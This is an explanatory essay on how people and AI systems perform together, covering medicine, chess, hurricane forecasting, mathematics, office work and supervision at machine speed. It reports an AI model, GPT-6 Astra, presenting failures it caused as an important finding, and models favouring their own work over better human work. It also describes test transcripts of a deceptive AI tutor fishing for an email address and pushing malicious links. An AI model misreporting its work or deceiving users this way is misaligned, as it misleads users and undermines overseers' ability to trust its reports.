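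Only 171 of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis* included a score for the AI working alone, so we can't tell from the rest whether the person was needed. Companies may know even less about their own use of AI. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and recommends that they run randomised tests of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

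### Letting software choose between the answers

If people are bad at deciding when to trust an AI, software might choose between the person's answer and the AI's for each question, which is called *routing*. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested routing on 1,886 questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Some were about long stories or graduate-level science, and others needed a web search. For the rest, participants read a transcript in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone and judged whether its behaviour was suspicious.

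OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers took its most common answer. They also recruited 420 people online, who could search the web, and took the majority answer of three people for each question. After dropping one set of questions that was too easy for the AI, they kept 952 for the final test. The AI got 68.9 per cent of these right, the people 49.9 per cent, and the best routing rules 69.3 per cent.

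That gain amounts to about four questions out of 952. It could easily be due to chance, since an experiment of this size would detect a real effect that small only about 5 per cent of the time. The people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 per cent of questions, so a router that always chose correctly between them would have reached about 78 per cent. The actual rules achieved less than a twentieth of that possible gain.

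These rules failed partly because they relied on confidence. The simplest rule used the AI's answer unless its confidence fell below some level, and others also used the people's confidence. But on the deception transcripts, the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. When one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence only about half the time. On a broader sample of questions, the best measure of confidence ranked the right answer higher about 80 per cent of the time.

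Even a good measure of the AI's uncertainty wouldn't have been enough, because questions that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. On the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident, it was right only 37.7 per cent of the time and individual people 28.4 per cent, so sending each of those questions to one person would have made the results worse. A router has to estimate when the person is likely to be right, as well as when the AI is likely to be wrong. Few questions met both conditions, so the rules used the AI's answer for 93 to 99 per cent of questions.

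People and GPT-5-mini made different kinds of mistakes. In transcripts where an AI tutor had a hidden aim, people detected when the tutor was steering the conversation to get a researcher's email address, while GPT-5-mini detected suspicious links disguised as teaching material. So a router choosing between their answers might do better if it considered the type of question. Shi and colleagues later tried a router that used the content of each question. It kept more of the people's correct answers than a router based on how consistently the AI answered, but it also discarded more of the AI's correct answers.

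Shi and colleagues tested routing with much more evenly matched partners: Anthropic's Sonnet was less than 3 points more accurate than the people in the study. A perfect router would have been right 78.0 per cent of the time, almost 13 points more than Sonnet. They tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and partners, and for each one counted the routing rule that did best on the test questions. Although this method favours routing, the average result was still 0.3 points below the better partner. Low human accuracy therefore can't be the only reason that routing fails.

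### Showing people the AI's best answers

Xu and colleagues also tried to improve the people's answers by showing them the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, but only on the questions where the AI was least confident. On the 122 test questions, individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the AI's 37.7. The majority answer of three people was correct on one more question than the AI's answer.

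Most of the improvement came from people accepting good suggestions. On questions the AI had answered correctly, individual accuracy rose from 43.5 to 60.9 per cent. On questions the AI had got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3 to 24.6 per cent, which could be due to chance. Even when the AI was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61 per cent of the time. They also tended to focus on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

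Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing three candidate answers in random order and hiding the AI's confidence. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 per cent with the candidates and 62.5 per cent without them. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. On one set of deception questions, when the AI's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 per cent of the time.

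This is a problem for oversight, because someone who checks an AI is useful mainly when the AI is wrong. The same thing happened when people judged whether an AI agent's plans were safe. People without help recognised 89.7 per cent of the unsafe plans. Those who saw the candidate answers recognised 81.2 per cent, although they were better at approving safe plans. Shi and colleagues didn't assign people to the groups at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

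Dividing a question into smaller parts had mixed results. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break each question into subtasks, answer those it was confident about and pass the rest to a person. This helped with factual questions that needed several separate searches, but on the deception transcripts every final answer was wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor chatted about gardening while trying to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover and cats. None covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, and the person could help only with the subtasks GPT-5-mini had produced.

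### Doctors working with AI

Medicine has some of the best experiments, because doctors are experts and many cases have an agreed answer. In an influential early one, a 2023 working paper, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading of the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless doctors could correct these mistakes, it would usually be best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

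Goh and colleagues found a similar problem with chatbots in 2024. They randomly assigned 50 American doctors to use either their usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases, and was scored on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The doctors' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

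The doctors may have written poor prompts, or stuck to their first impression and dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial didn't test any of these explanations, and that its result is compatible with anything from a 4-point loss to an 8-point benefit. A trial of 92 doctors who had to decide how to manage patients, not just diagnose them, did find a benefit. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, and they spent about two minutes longer on each case.

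Later trials have mostly found larger benefits. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial, 70 clinicians used a version of GPT customised for collaboration. The clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer and its sources.

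| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, 2025 | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2026 | 71% | 83% | 87.5% |

The trials used different cases and scoring, so figures can be compared only within a row. The last figure for the dermatology trial follows from its counts, which imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions. In the 2025 trial, the difference between the clinicians with AI and the AI alone could be due to chance.

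The dermatology trial shows how the doctors ended up less accurate than the AI. In 171 decisions the doctor was at first wrong and the AI right, and the doctor switched to the AI's answer in 110 of them. In another 48 the doctor was at first right and the AI wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer in 31. The doctors clearly weren't accepting the AI's answers blindly, but they rejected 61 right answers and only 31 wrong ones. If accuracy is all that matters, they would have done better in these cases by always accepting the AI's answer.

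The sources that the AI cited strongly affected whether doctors accepted its answers, both right and wrong. When doctors thought that at least one source supported a correct AI answer, they adopted it 77 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent when they thought none did. When the AI was wrong, doctors kept their own right answer 92 per cent of the time if they saw no supporting source, but only 35 per cent of the time if they thought a source supported the AI. The 35 per cent figure comes from only 23 decisions, and the AI was Llama-4 Scout, an openly available model well behind the best of 2026. Still, the results suggest that citations, which are supposed to let doctors check an AI, can also make its mistakes more convincing.

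AI help can also make doctors more confident in wrong diagnoses. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) reports a trial in which 76 doctors diagnosed rare diseases. All had access to the internet, and 36 also had a specialised AI called RaDaR. The doctors with RaDaR were more accurate, though they still averaged only 49 per cent, and when they were wrong, they were more often highly confident. A confident doctor may be slower to order another test or ask a colleague, which could cancel some of the benefit.

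*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) includes the trial closest to current practice, and the project has since grown to include GPT-5.4. Its 100 cases come from real questions that family doctors and other generalists sent to specialists at Stanford. Panels of specialists rated thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a particular blood test, by how much each would help or harm the patient medically, ignoring cost. The researchers then had 101 American generalists write plans for some of the cases, using conventional sources, GPT-5.4 or any tool they liked.

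Doctors did better when they had access to AI, and the benefit was greater among those who used it. Even with AI, they scored below the leading models working alone. In their chats, GPT-5.4 often recommended something useful that the doctor then left out. Wu and colleagues calculate that adding all its recommendations to the doctors' own plans would have produced higher scores than either those plans or GPT-5.4 as the doctors had used it.

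This result is promising because it means the doctors had thought of useful things that GPT-5.4 hadn't. A treatment plan can include good ideas from both partners, whereas choosing between two diagnoses means giving one up. The doctors would have contributed most by adding to the AI's list, and they did worse by selecting from it. However, no doctor accepted everything on the list, and doing so would remove the doctor's check on bad advice.

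### Short trials, known answers and rare errors

Most of these experiments tested people who had barely used the tool. In Wu and colleagues' trial, doctors using GPT-5.4 exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case. Goh's doctors had an hour. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show whether a doctor who had worked with one system for a year, and had seen how her patients fared, would be much better at recognising its mistakes or would have stopped looking for them.

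Using the tool more might not be enough training, since the number of messages in Wu's trial didn't predict how well doctors did. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, found that the format of a model's advice had a large effect overall, although neither a standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses clearly improved doctors' accuracy. A disappointing result may therefore be due more to the way an AI's answer was presented than to partnership in general.

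Researchers also need tasks with answers they can check. This can favour the AI, because a model may have seen a public test's questions during training. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) avoided this problem by collecting predictions about new ventures before anyone knew how they would turn out. Averaging the predictions of the best human expert and the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked the ventures no better than the model alone. But the researchers combined the predictions afterwards, and a conversation between the expert and the model might have produced better predictions than either made alone.

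The choice of tasks can favour people too. Shi and colleagues left out any set of questions on which their screening AI was right at least 70 per cent of the time, because people would have had little to correct. That is sensible for studying how people correct an AI, but it makes people look more useful than they would be across all the work companies might give an AI.

Average scores can miss the main reason for keeping a person involved. A referee of the 2024 meta-analysis raised this objection to an early draft, in comments included in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The referee argued that hospitals and courts keep people involved because they fear rare, disastrous errors, and that software can fail badly even if only one line in a thousand is wrong. A person who slightly lowers average accuracy but prevents a few disasters could be well worth having. Vaccaro and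 colleagues accept this in the published version and recommend measures that give more weight to serious errors.

The objection is right about what to measure, but it depends on people catching the disasters. The unsafe plans in Shi's study suggest that people catch fewer after seeing the AI's suggestions. In medicine, the worst mistakes may also be hard to see. Wu and colleagues found that individual AI systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, and more than 80 per cent of these errors were omissions. A doctor who checks an AI's plan for bad advice won't find a test that the plan omits. She has to think of the test herself, which is a good reason to write her own plan before reading the AI's.

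### Where the two together did best

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of complementarity. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants managed a product's stock, deciding each period how much to order. If they ordered too little, they lost sales, and if too much, they paid to store the excess. A standard formula recommended an amount, and in some rounds a language model adjusted that recommendation and explained why before the participant decided.

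| Who placed the orders | Average score (higher is more profitable) |
| --- | --- |
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model, using the formula | 0.482 |
| Person, using the formula | 0.466 |
| Person, using the formula and the model's advice | 0.534 |
| Language model, with occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |

People who saw the AI's advice and made the final decision did about 10 per cent better than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. One reason is that the two were almost equally good, and Steyvers and colleagues' model also predicts the largest gains in that case. Participants could also see the results of each order before placing the next, so they had a chance to notice when the AI was going wrong.

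Missing deliveries are the best example. For one product, some shipments never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock on the way and ordered too little. The language model sometimes detected this and sometimes followed the formula. When it didn't detect the problem, people often did, and ordered more. They also reacted to sudden changes in demand and to the seasons. Baek and colleagues point out that these are the same kinds of judgement that made the model better than the formula. People and the model had similar skills but didn't always make the same mistakes.

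This advantage may not last. The language models that Baek and colleagues compared were fast, light versions such as Gemini 3 Flash, and a stronger one might spot every missing shipment. There is already a hint of this in the results for a blazer, which the model managed well by itself. The average person with its advice did slightly worse than the better of the person and the model working alone, though the difference could be chance. Even so, Baek and colleagues calculate from the spread of scores across participants that, whichever product they managed, at least 30 per cent of people did better with the model than either would have done alone.

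Fact-checking is another promising case. In a study by Jain and colleagues, which Xu and colleagues used to plan theirs, people were right 80.6 per cent of the time, the AI 87.7 per cent and a combination of the two 89.3 per cent. People relied on the AI more sensibly when they saw the search results and evidence it had found but not its verdict, which is the opposite of showing them its most likely answers. Without the verdict, they had to reach their own conclusions, so they were less likely to copy the AI's mistakes.

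People who are much weaker than the AI at a task may sometimes improve on its results as well. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 students tried to diagnose three written cases. Those with ChatGPT-4o named the right disease 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without it. They also did better than ChatGPT-4o alone, which would be an exception to the pattern in the meta-analysis if it held up. But the trial used only three cases, so the students' lead over ChatGPT-4o could be due to a single case on which it happened to do badly.

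In some rounds of the inventory experiment, the language model placed all the orders and the participant could give it strategic advice only once every four periods. The model scored 0.464 with this advice and 0.482 without any human involvement. Participants improved on the model only when they decided on every order themselves.

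## Fields in which machines overtook the people they assisted

Chess players have teamed up with computers since 1998, so chess, unlike those short experiments, can show what happens to a partnership as the machine keeps improving. For perhaps a decade, a person with a program could do better than a program alone, and then the person's contribution shrank almost to nothing. AI overtook official hurricane forecasters within a season or so, and in 2026 it solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. At one research organisation, however, AI hasn't yet matched the staff at their own jobs.

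### Chess

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. In June 1998, Kasparov played six games against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format he called Advanced Chess, in which each player had a computer at the board to help him. Kasparov used the program Fritz 5 and Topalov used ChessBase 7.0, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*. The player Ozymandias (2019) explains in a history of the format that in any one game the players could consult an engine, which searches for good moves, or a database of past games, but not both.

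The match ended 3–3. Kasparov recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier. He thought the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are too few to prove him right, but the explanation makes sense, since a tool that catches blunders gives more help to the player who makes more of them.

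*Chess of the Future -or- Chess of the Past?* (2010) lists Advanced Chess events in León until 2002. Online *freestyle* tournaments followed, in which any combination of people and computers could enter as a team. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that two amateurs with three computers won the June 2005 tournament, beating teams of strong grandmasters. The amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, had American ratings of 1685 and 1398. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 1685 would score about one point in 200 games against a grandmaster rated 2600.

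Kasparov credited Cramton and Stephen's win to their skill at directing the computers to look deeply into the right positions. They can't have won by knowing more about chess than their opponents. Kasparov also wrote that Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with an ordinary laptop.

This is some of the best evidence that people can improve on a machine much stronger than they are. The doctor in the override example had to recognise which of the AI's answers to doubt, and the amateurs seem to have learned to do that. Having three computers would have helped, because any disagreement between them marks a position worth studying longer. But this was one tournament, and nobody entered the same three computers without Cramton and Stephen to measure how much the two players contributed.

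Correspondence chess shows how the advantage disappeared. Players have days to choose each move, and the international federation lets them use engines. Before engines were strong, the best players won by wide margins. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, an article by a leading correspondence player, reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. The article's author won the 1996 North American Invitational by nine, when the engines on sale were too weak to matter much.

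The world championship final that ended in October 2022 was very different. *32nd iccf wc statistics*, a forum post, reports that Jon Edwards won the title on a tie-break with two wins and 14 draws. Of the 136 games, 119 were draws, and one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. Excluding his games, 116 of 120 were draws, or 97 per cent. The other 16 finalists therefore averaged half a decisive game each against one another, in an event that lasted more than two years.

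Another player, writing in *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE*, put the draw rate among nearly 1,000 top players above 95 per cent, over more than 14,000 games, and thought the problem predated the neural-network engines that appeared from 2020. A player quoted in Blass's *Chess is a Draw* wrote in May 2024 that every game in the world championship then under way was being drawn, except those of a finalist who had died.

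Most experts believe that chess is a draw with best play. If they are right, two perfect players would also draw, so a draw doesn't show that the people contributed nothing. But in that case the engines are already good enough to draw, and a person can't improve on that result.

Dating the change is harder because most of the evidence is players' recollections. In Ozymandias, *Draws are getting cheaper, are 15W enough?*, the same player reports reaching the top of freestyle chess by 2012 without losing a game, and losing one in 2014. At a later event, the top 20 players lost only a couple of games between them. People probably improved on engines by a clear margin from some time before 2005 to the early 2010s, and by a little for a few years after that.

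Correspondence players still have the final say over every move, since the server accepts whatever they submit, but this makes almost no difference to the result unless they choose badly. Tournament organisers have more influence, and they have been changing the rules. ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* describes a trial that breaks ties by giving different kinds of draw different values. In *ICCF tries to value draws*, a player replying to Uski mentions another trial in which games start from unbalanced openings, to stop them all ending in draws.

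Most chess players, though, have gone back to playing without computers. An engine on a phone can beat the world champion, but human chess has survived because people care more about seeing what the champion does than about seeing the best moves.

### Hurricane forecasting

People kept their place in chess because audiences still enjoy watching them compete. Hurricane forecasters can't keep their place that way, because a forecast is valued for its accuracy.

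Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have long worked with computer models that calculate the weather from the laws of physics. AI weather models, which learn patterns from past weather instead, have existed since about 2022, according to WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the centre began using Google DeepMind's model in its official forecasts in 2025, and that by the end of that season the model was already among the best at predicting a storm's path and strength. New models usually need years of refinement to perform that well.

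Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that the model then beat the official forecasts themselves at predicting storms' paths for two seasons in a row. Up to 6 September 2026, its advantage reached 30 per cent for forecasts five days ahead. An improvement of that size would reduce an average miss of 200 miles to 140. The model was about as accurate as the official forecasts on storm strength. The figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, so they are more trustworthy than if Google had supplied them.

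The official forecasters had this model among their tools and still did worse than the model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same result on average when the AI was the stronger partner, but here the people are experienced specialists with a strong reason to get it right. Part of the gap may come from deliberate caution. Forecasters avoid moving a predicted landfall back and forth every few hours because people stop trusting a forecast that keeps changing, and this makes their forecasts less accurate when a sudden change turns out to be right.

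When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models first predicted it would head for south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle. One correct forecast could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for two seasons of results. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model gives up to an extra day of warning on average. The company has released the model for anyone to use.

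People still issue the warnings, as Agence France-Presse pointed out in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). Their decisions depend on the value they place on preventing harm as well as on the forecast. Suppose that evacuating a stretch of coast would cost $50 million and prevent $500 million of harm if the hurricane hit. On average, evacuating is worthwhile if the chance of a hit is more than 10 per cent. A better model might correctly raise the estimate from 6 to 14 per cent and so change the decision, but it can't show that $500 million was the right value to put on the lives of the people who might drown.

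That leaves people with an important but possibly small job. Officials could agree on the 10 per cent threshold in the spring and let a program issue every warning until the winter. They have good reasons not to yet, because the roads may be flooded or a hospital may need another six hours, and the model has no data on either. Both are private information, so people's advantage here may not last.

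Forecasters also have to decide which model to trust. AI models vary in quality, as Lowry (2026) stresses in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*. But the best guide to a model's quality is its past accuracy, and measuring that takes much less skill than forecasting.

### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

AI's mathematical results in the autumn of 2026 show several ways of dividing the work between people and machines. Two of them concern long-studied problems in computer science. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, which takes about *n*² steps by the obvious methods. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two places on a map of *n* places, which takes about *n*³ steps. For decades, computer scientists had relied on the assumptions that no method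 could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 5 October 2026) refuted both.

The new methods reduce the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, the 3SUM method would save about 1 per cent of the steps, and extra overhead could easily cancel that saving. The result matters because researchers had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems have no fast solution, and those arguments have lost their support.

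An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, according to a note by Vassilevska Williams on how she and Alman wrote it up. The two then simplified the proof and strengthened the result. This was complementarity in the strict sense, because they improved on what the model had done alone. But they joined after the main discovery, and another run of the model might have found the same improvements.

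In Google DeepMind's work on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a person took part earlier. The conjecture, which dates from the 1980s, predicts how often each kind of *class group* should appear. A class group measures how badly a number system fails to have unique factorisation. Among ordinary whole numbers, 6 breaks down only into 2 × 3, but if √−5 is allowed, it is also (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5).

DeepMind's AI agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, used an internal version of Gemini 4 to prove one case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture, Radar Digital reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (December 2026). The company posted the work on 2 December, and a computer checked the main theorems. An expert's advice on which approach to try could save a team of agents an enormous amount of work. But no second team worked unguided, so nobody can tell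 whether Pagano's guidance was essential or just made the work faster.

In November, physicists chosen by OpenAI examined its AI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside atoms. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that they affirmed the version written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean can check every step, but people still have to confirm that the theorem it checked is the one physicists meant. The company hasn't released the written proof, which runs to 1,147 pages and would take almost four months to read at ten pages a day.

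Mathematicians now do more of their work at the start of a project, choosing a problem, and at the end, working out what the proof means. The work at the end looks less secure, because a model that can find a proof can probably also learn to shorten and explain it. Choosing problems depends partly on what mathematicians find interesting, which a proof can't settle. If they care about understanding mathematics as well as knowing which statements are true, they also have a reason to read proofs they could safely take on trust, much as chess players have a reason to play even though computers play better.

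### Professional work

AI has done less well in most office work, which lacks the clear standards of success that exist for proofs and hurricane tracks. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

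*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 per cent of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. At that rate, a report with 20 requirements would miss seven, and someone at Epoch would have to find and fix them. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

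GPT-6 Astra made the most revealing mistake. In a pilot experiment, it set the length limit for other models' answers too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, and a reader who saw only the finished report could easily have believed it.

Hong (2026) explains in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none of the six met the standard for staff on any task. But Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65. Two Claude models were as good as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

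That last fault matters most for the division of labour, because if models can't tell that a person's work is better than theirs, somebody else has to judge it. A model that missed a few requirements would be easy to supervise if a second copy could spot them. Epoch also found a large gap between two models that roughly tie on its index of benchmark scores, so an employer can't rely on benchmarks to decide which jobs to hand over.

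Epoch is a small organisation with particular tastes, and another employer might accept a chart that Epoch's designers find cluttered. The test also gave models only one attempt, whereas a new employee would get comments on a draft. It is therefore weak evidence of how well a person and a model would work together, and better evidence of whether the model could do the work without the person.

Two other tests also show that people are still needed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents invent a training technique as good as one that researchers had recently published. The agents achieved at most 15 per cent of the published technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects, from architecture to animation, and human judges compare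 each result with a paid professional's (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The best agent now matches or beats the professional on 16.1 per cent of the projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

Eight months earlier that figure was 2.5 per cent, so the number of projects rose from about 6 to about 39. Epoch has seen the same process in its own work. It dropped a simple chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

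### How long the partnerships lasted

| Field | When people clearly improved on the machine | What people do now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess with engines | From before 2005 to the early 2010s | Set the rules and submit the moves |
| Hurricane paths | Not on average since DeepMind's model arrived in 2025 | Issue warnings and weigh their costs |
| Mathematics | Still do in some projects | Choose problems, guide agents, simplify and interpret proofs |
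| Work at Epoch AI | Still do | Set tasks, then correct or reject the results |

Judging by the dates, partnerships may be getting shorter. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) argues something close to this, finding that AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level or above in one to two years. On GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, the best model scored 39 per cent in late 2023 against 65 per cent for experts, and models overtook the experts about a year later. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, but they needed experts to translate the problems and took days of computing. A year later its model scored 35 without translation and within the time allowed to human contestants.

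Both examples are sound, but the one-to-two-year figure excludes tasks on which AI is still behind or progress was slow. Chess programs took decades to reach the world champion's level. AI may also reach an expert's level before it makes the expert useless. These two events were many years apart in chess but almost simultaneous in hurricane forecasting.

One reason for the difference may be that a freestyle player could direct an engine during its search, by having it analyze a particular position more deeply, while a forecaster receives a finished prediction and can only adjust it or choose another. Pagano's work with DeepMind's agents was closer to freestyle chess, so mathematicians may stay useful for longer if they guide the search than if they wait for the result, though this is a guess from a few cases.

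Margondai and colleagues expect people to move from producing work to specifying and checking it. They distinguish two skills that are often both called judgement: knowing what to want and being able to tell whether a result is good. Licklider assigned both to people. In chess, hurricane forecasting and mathematics, people still decide what they want from the machine, but they now rely on other machines or on records to check the results. Chess players can't check an engine's move without another engine, comparing a hurricane model with the record of past storms tests it better than any forecaster's judgement could, and Lean checks proofs.

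People at Epoch do both, mainly because nobody has found an automatic way to score research reports. Their role as judges is therefore secure only until someone finds one, or until models stop preferring their own work to better work by people. Hong and colleagues expect the staff to hand over each task once AI meets their standard for it, as they have begun to do with charts.

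## Human supervision at machine speed and volume

Epoch AI's staff could judge the models' work because each model produced only 11 pieces. Someone who supervises a trading system or a large group of AI agents may face thousands of decisions an hour. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), published the same year as Licklider's paper, that people could lose control of their machines by being slow. He rejected the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they built it. He thought people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but if it worked much faster than they could think, they might understand it only after it had finished, too late for their criticism to matter.

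Wiener also argued that an off switch isn't enough, since people need to know when to use it. He imagined a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum production. The owner goes bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The process was slow enough for him to shut the factory on any day, but he didn't get the information he needed in time.

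In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) looked at the people who supervise automated factories and aircraft. Engineers automate a process because a computer controls it better than the operator does, but then ask the operator to check that the computer is working and to take over if it isn't.

Bainbridge thought people were badly suited both to monitoring an automated process and to taking over from it. Experiments had found that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over is even harder, because operators who have only watched a computer for years lose their fine control and have no up-to-date picture of the process. People who ran plants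 by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form that picture. A computer also tends to hand over control when something has gone wrong, which is when the operator needs to be more skilled than usual.

A supervisor can fail because the machine acts too quickly, because it does too much, or because she can't tell whether its actions are right. Fixing one of these problems often doesn't help with the others.

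### Speed

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had copied new trading software to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function split each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had traded enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares traded, and nobody had tested the function since.

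| New York time | What happened | What staff could see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From about 8:01 | Early orders set off an error message | 97 automatic emails about the error, of a kind that staff didn't usually read |
| 9:30 | The market opened, and the eighth server began sending orders without stopping | A large position building up in one account, on a screen that didn't show the account's $2 million limit |
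| Next 45 minutes | Staff removed the new software from the seven good servers, which then began making the same mistake | Position reports that were late and inaccurate |
| About 10:15 | The orders stopped | $3.5 billion of shares that Knight hadn't meant to buy, and $3.15 billion that it had sold without owning |

Knight had received 212 customer orders and made 4 million trades. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second, so they would have passed the account's limit in about one second, too quickly for any person to react.

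Slow reactions explain only part of the loss. Senior staff noticed the growing position when the market opened, but they spent most of an hour looking for the cause while the system kept trading and losing about $10 million a minute. Disconnecting the system first would have cost much less, but they had no written procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. The emails had also given Knight almost an hour and a half of warning. Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) described as the first enforcement of its rule on market access.

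Missile defence allows even less time. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight towards them. Their system sent out an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. FlightGlobal reported that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time.

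The Patriot crew's screen lacked most of the information they needed. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about, and the battery lacked the codes for a second type of identification signal. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider airspace. The computer was using broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than just those Iraq might have. The inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the Patriot crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and waiting would have been a mistake if the target had been a real missile.

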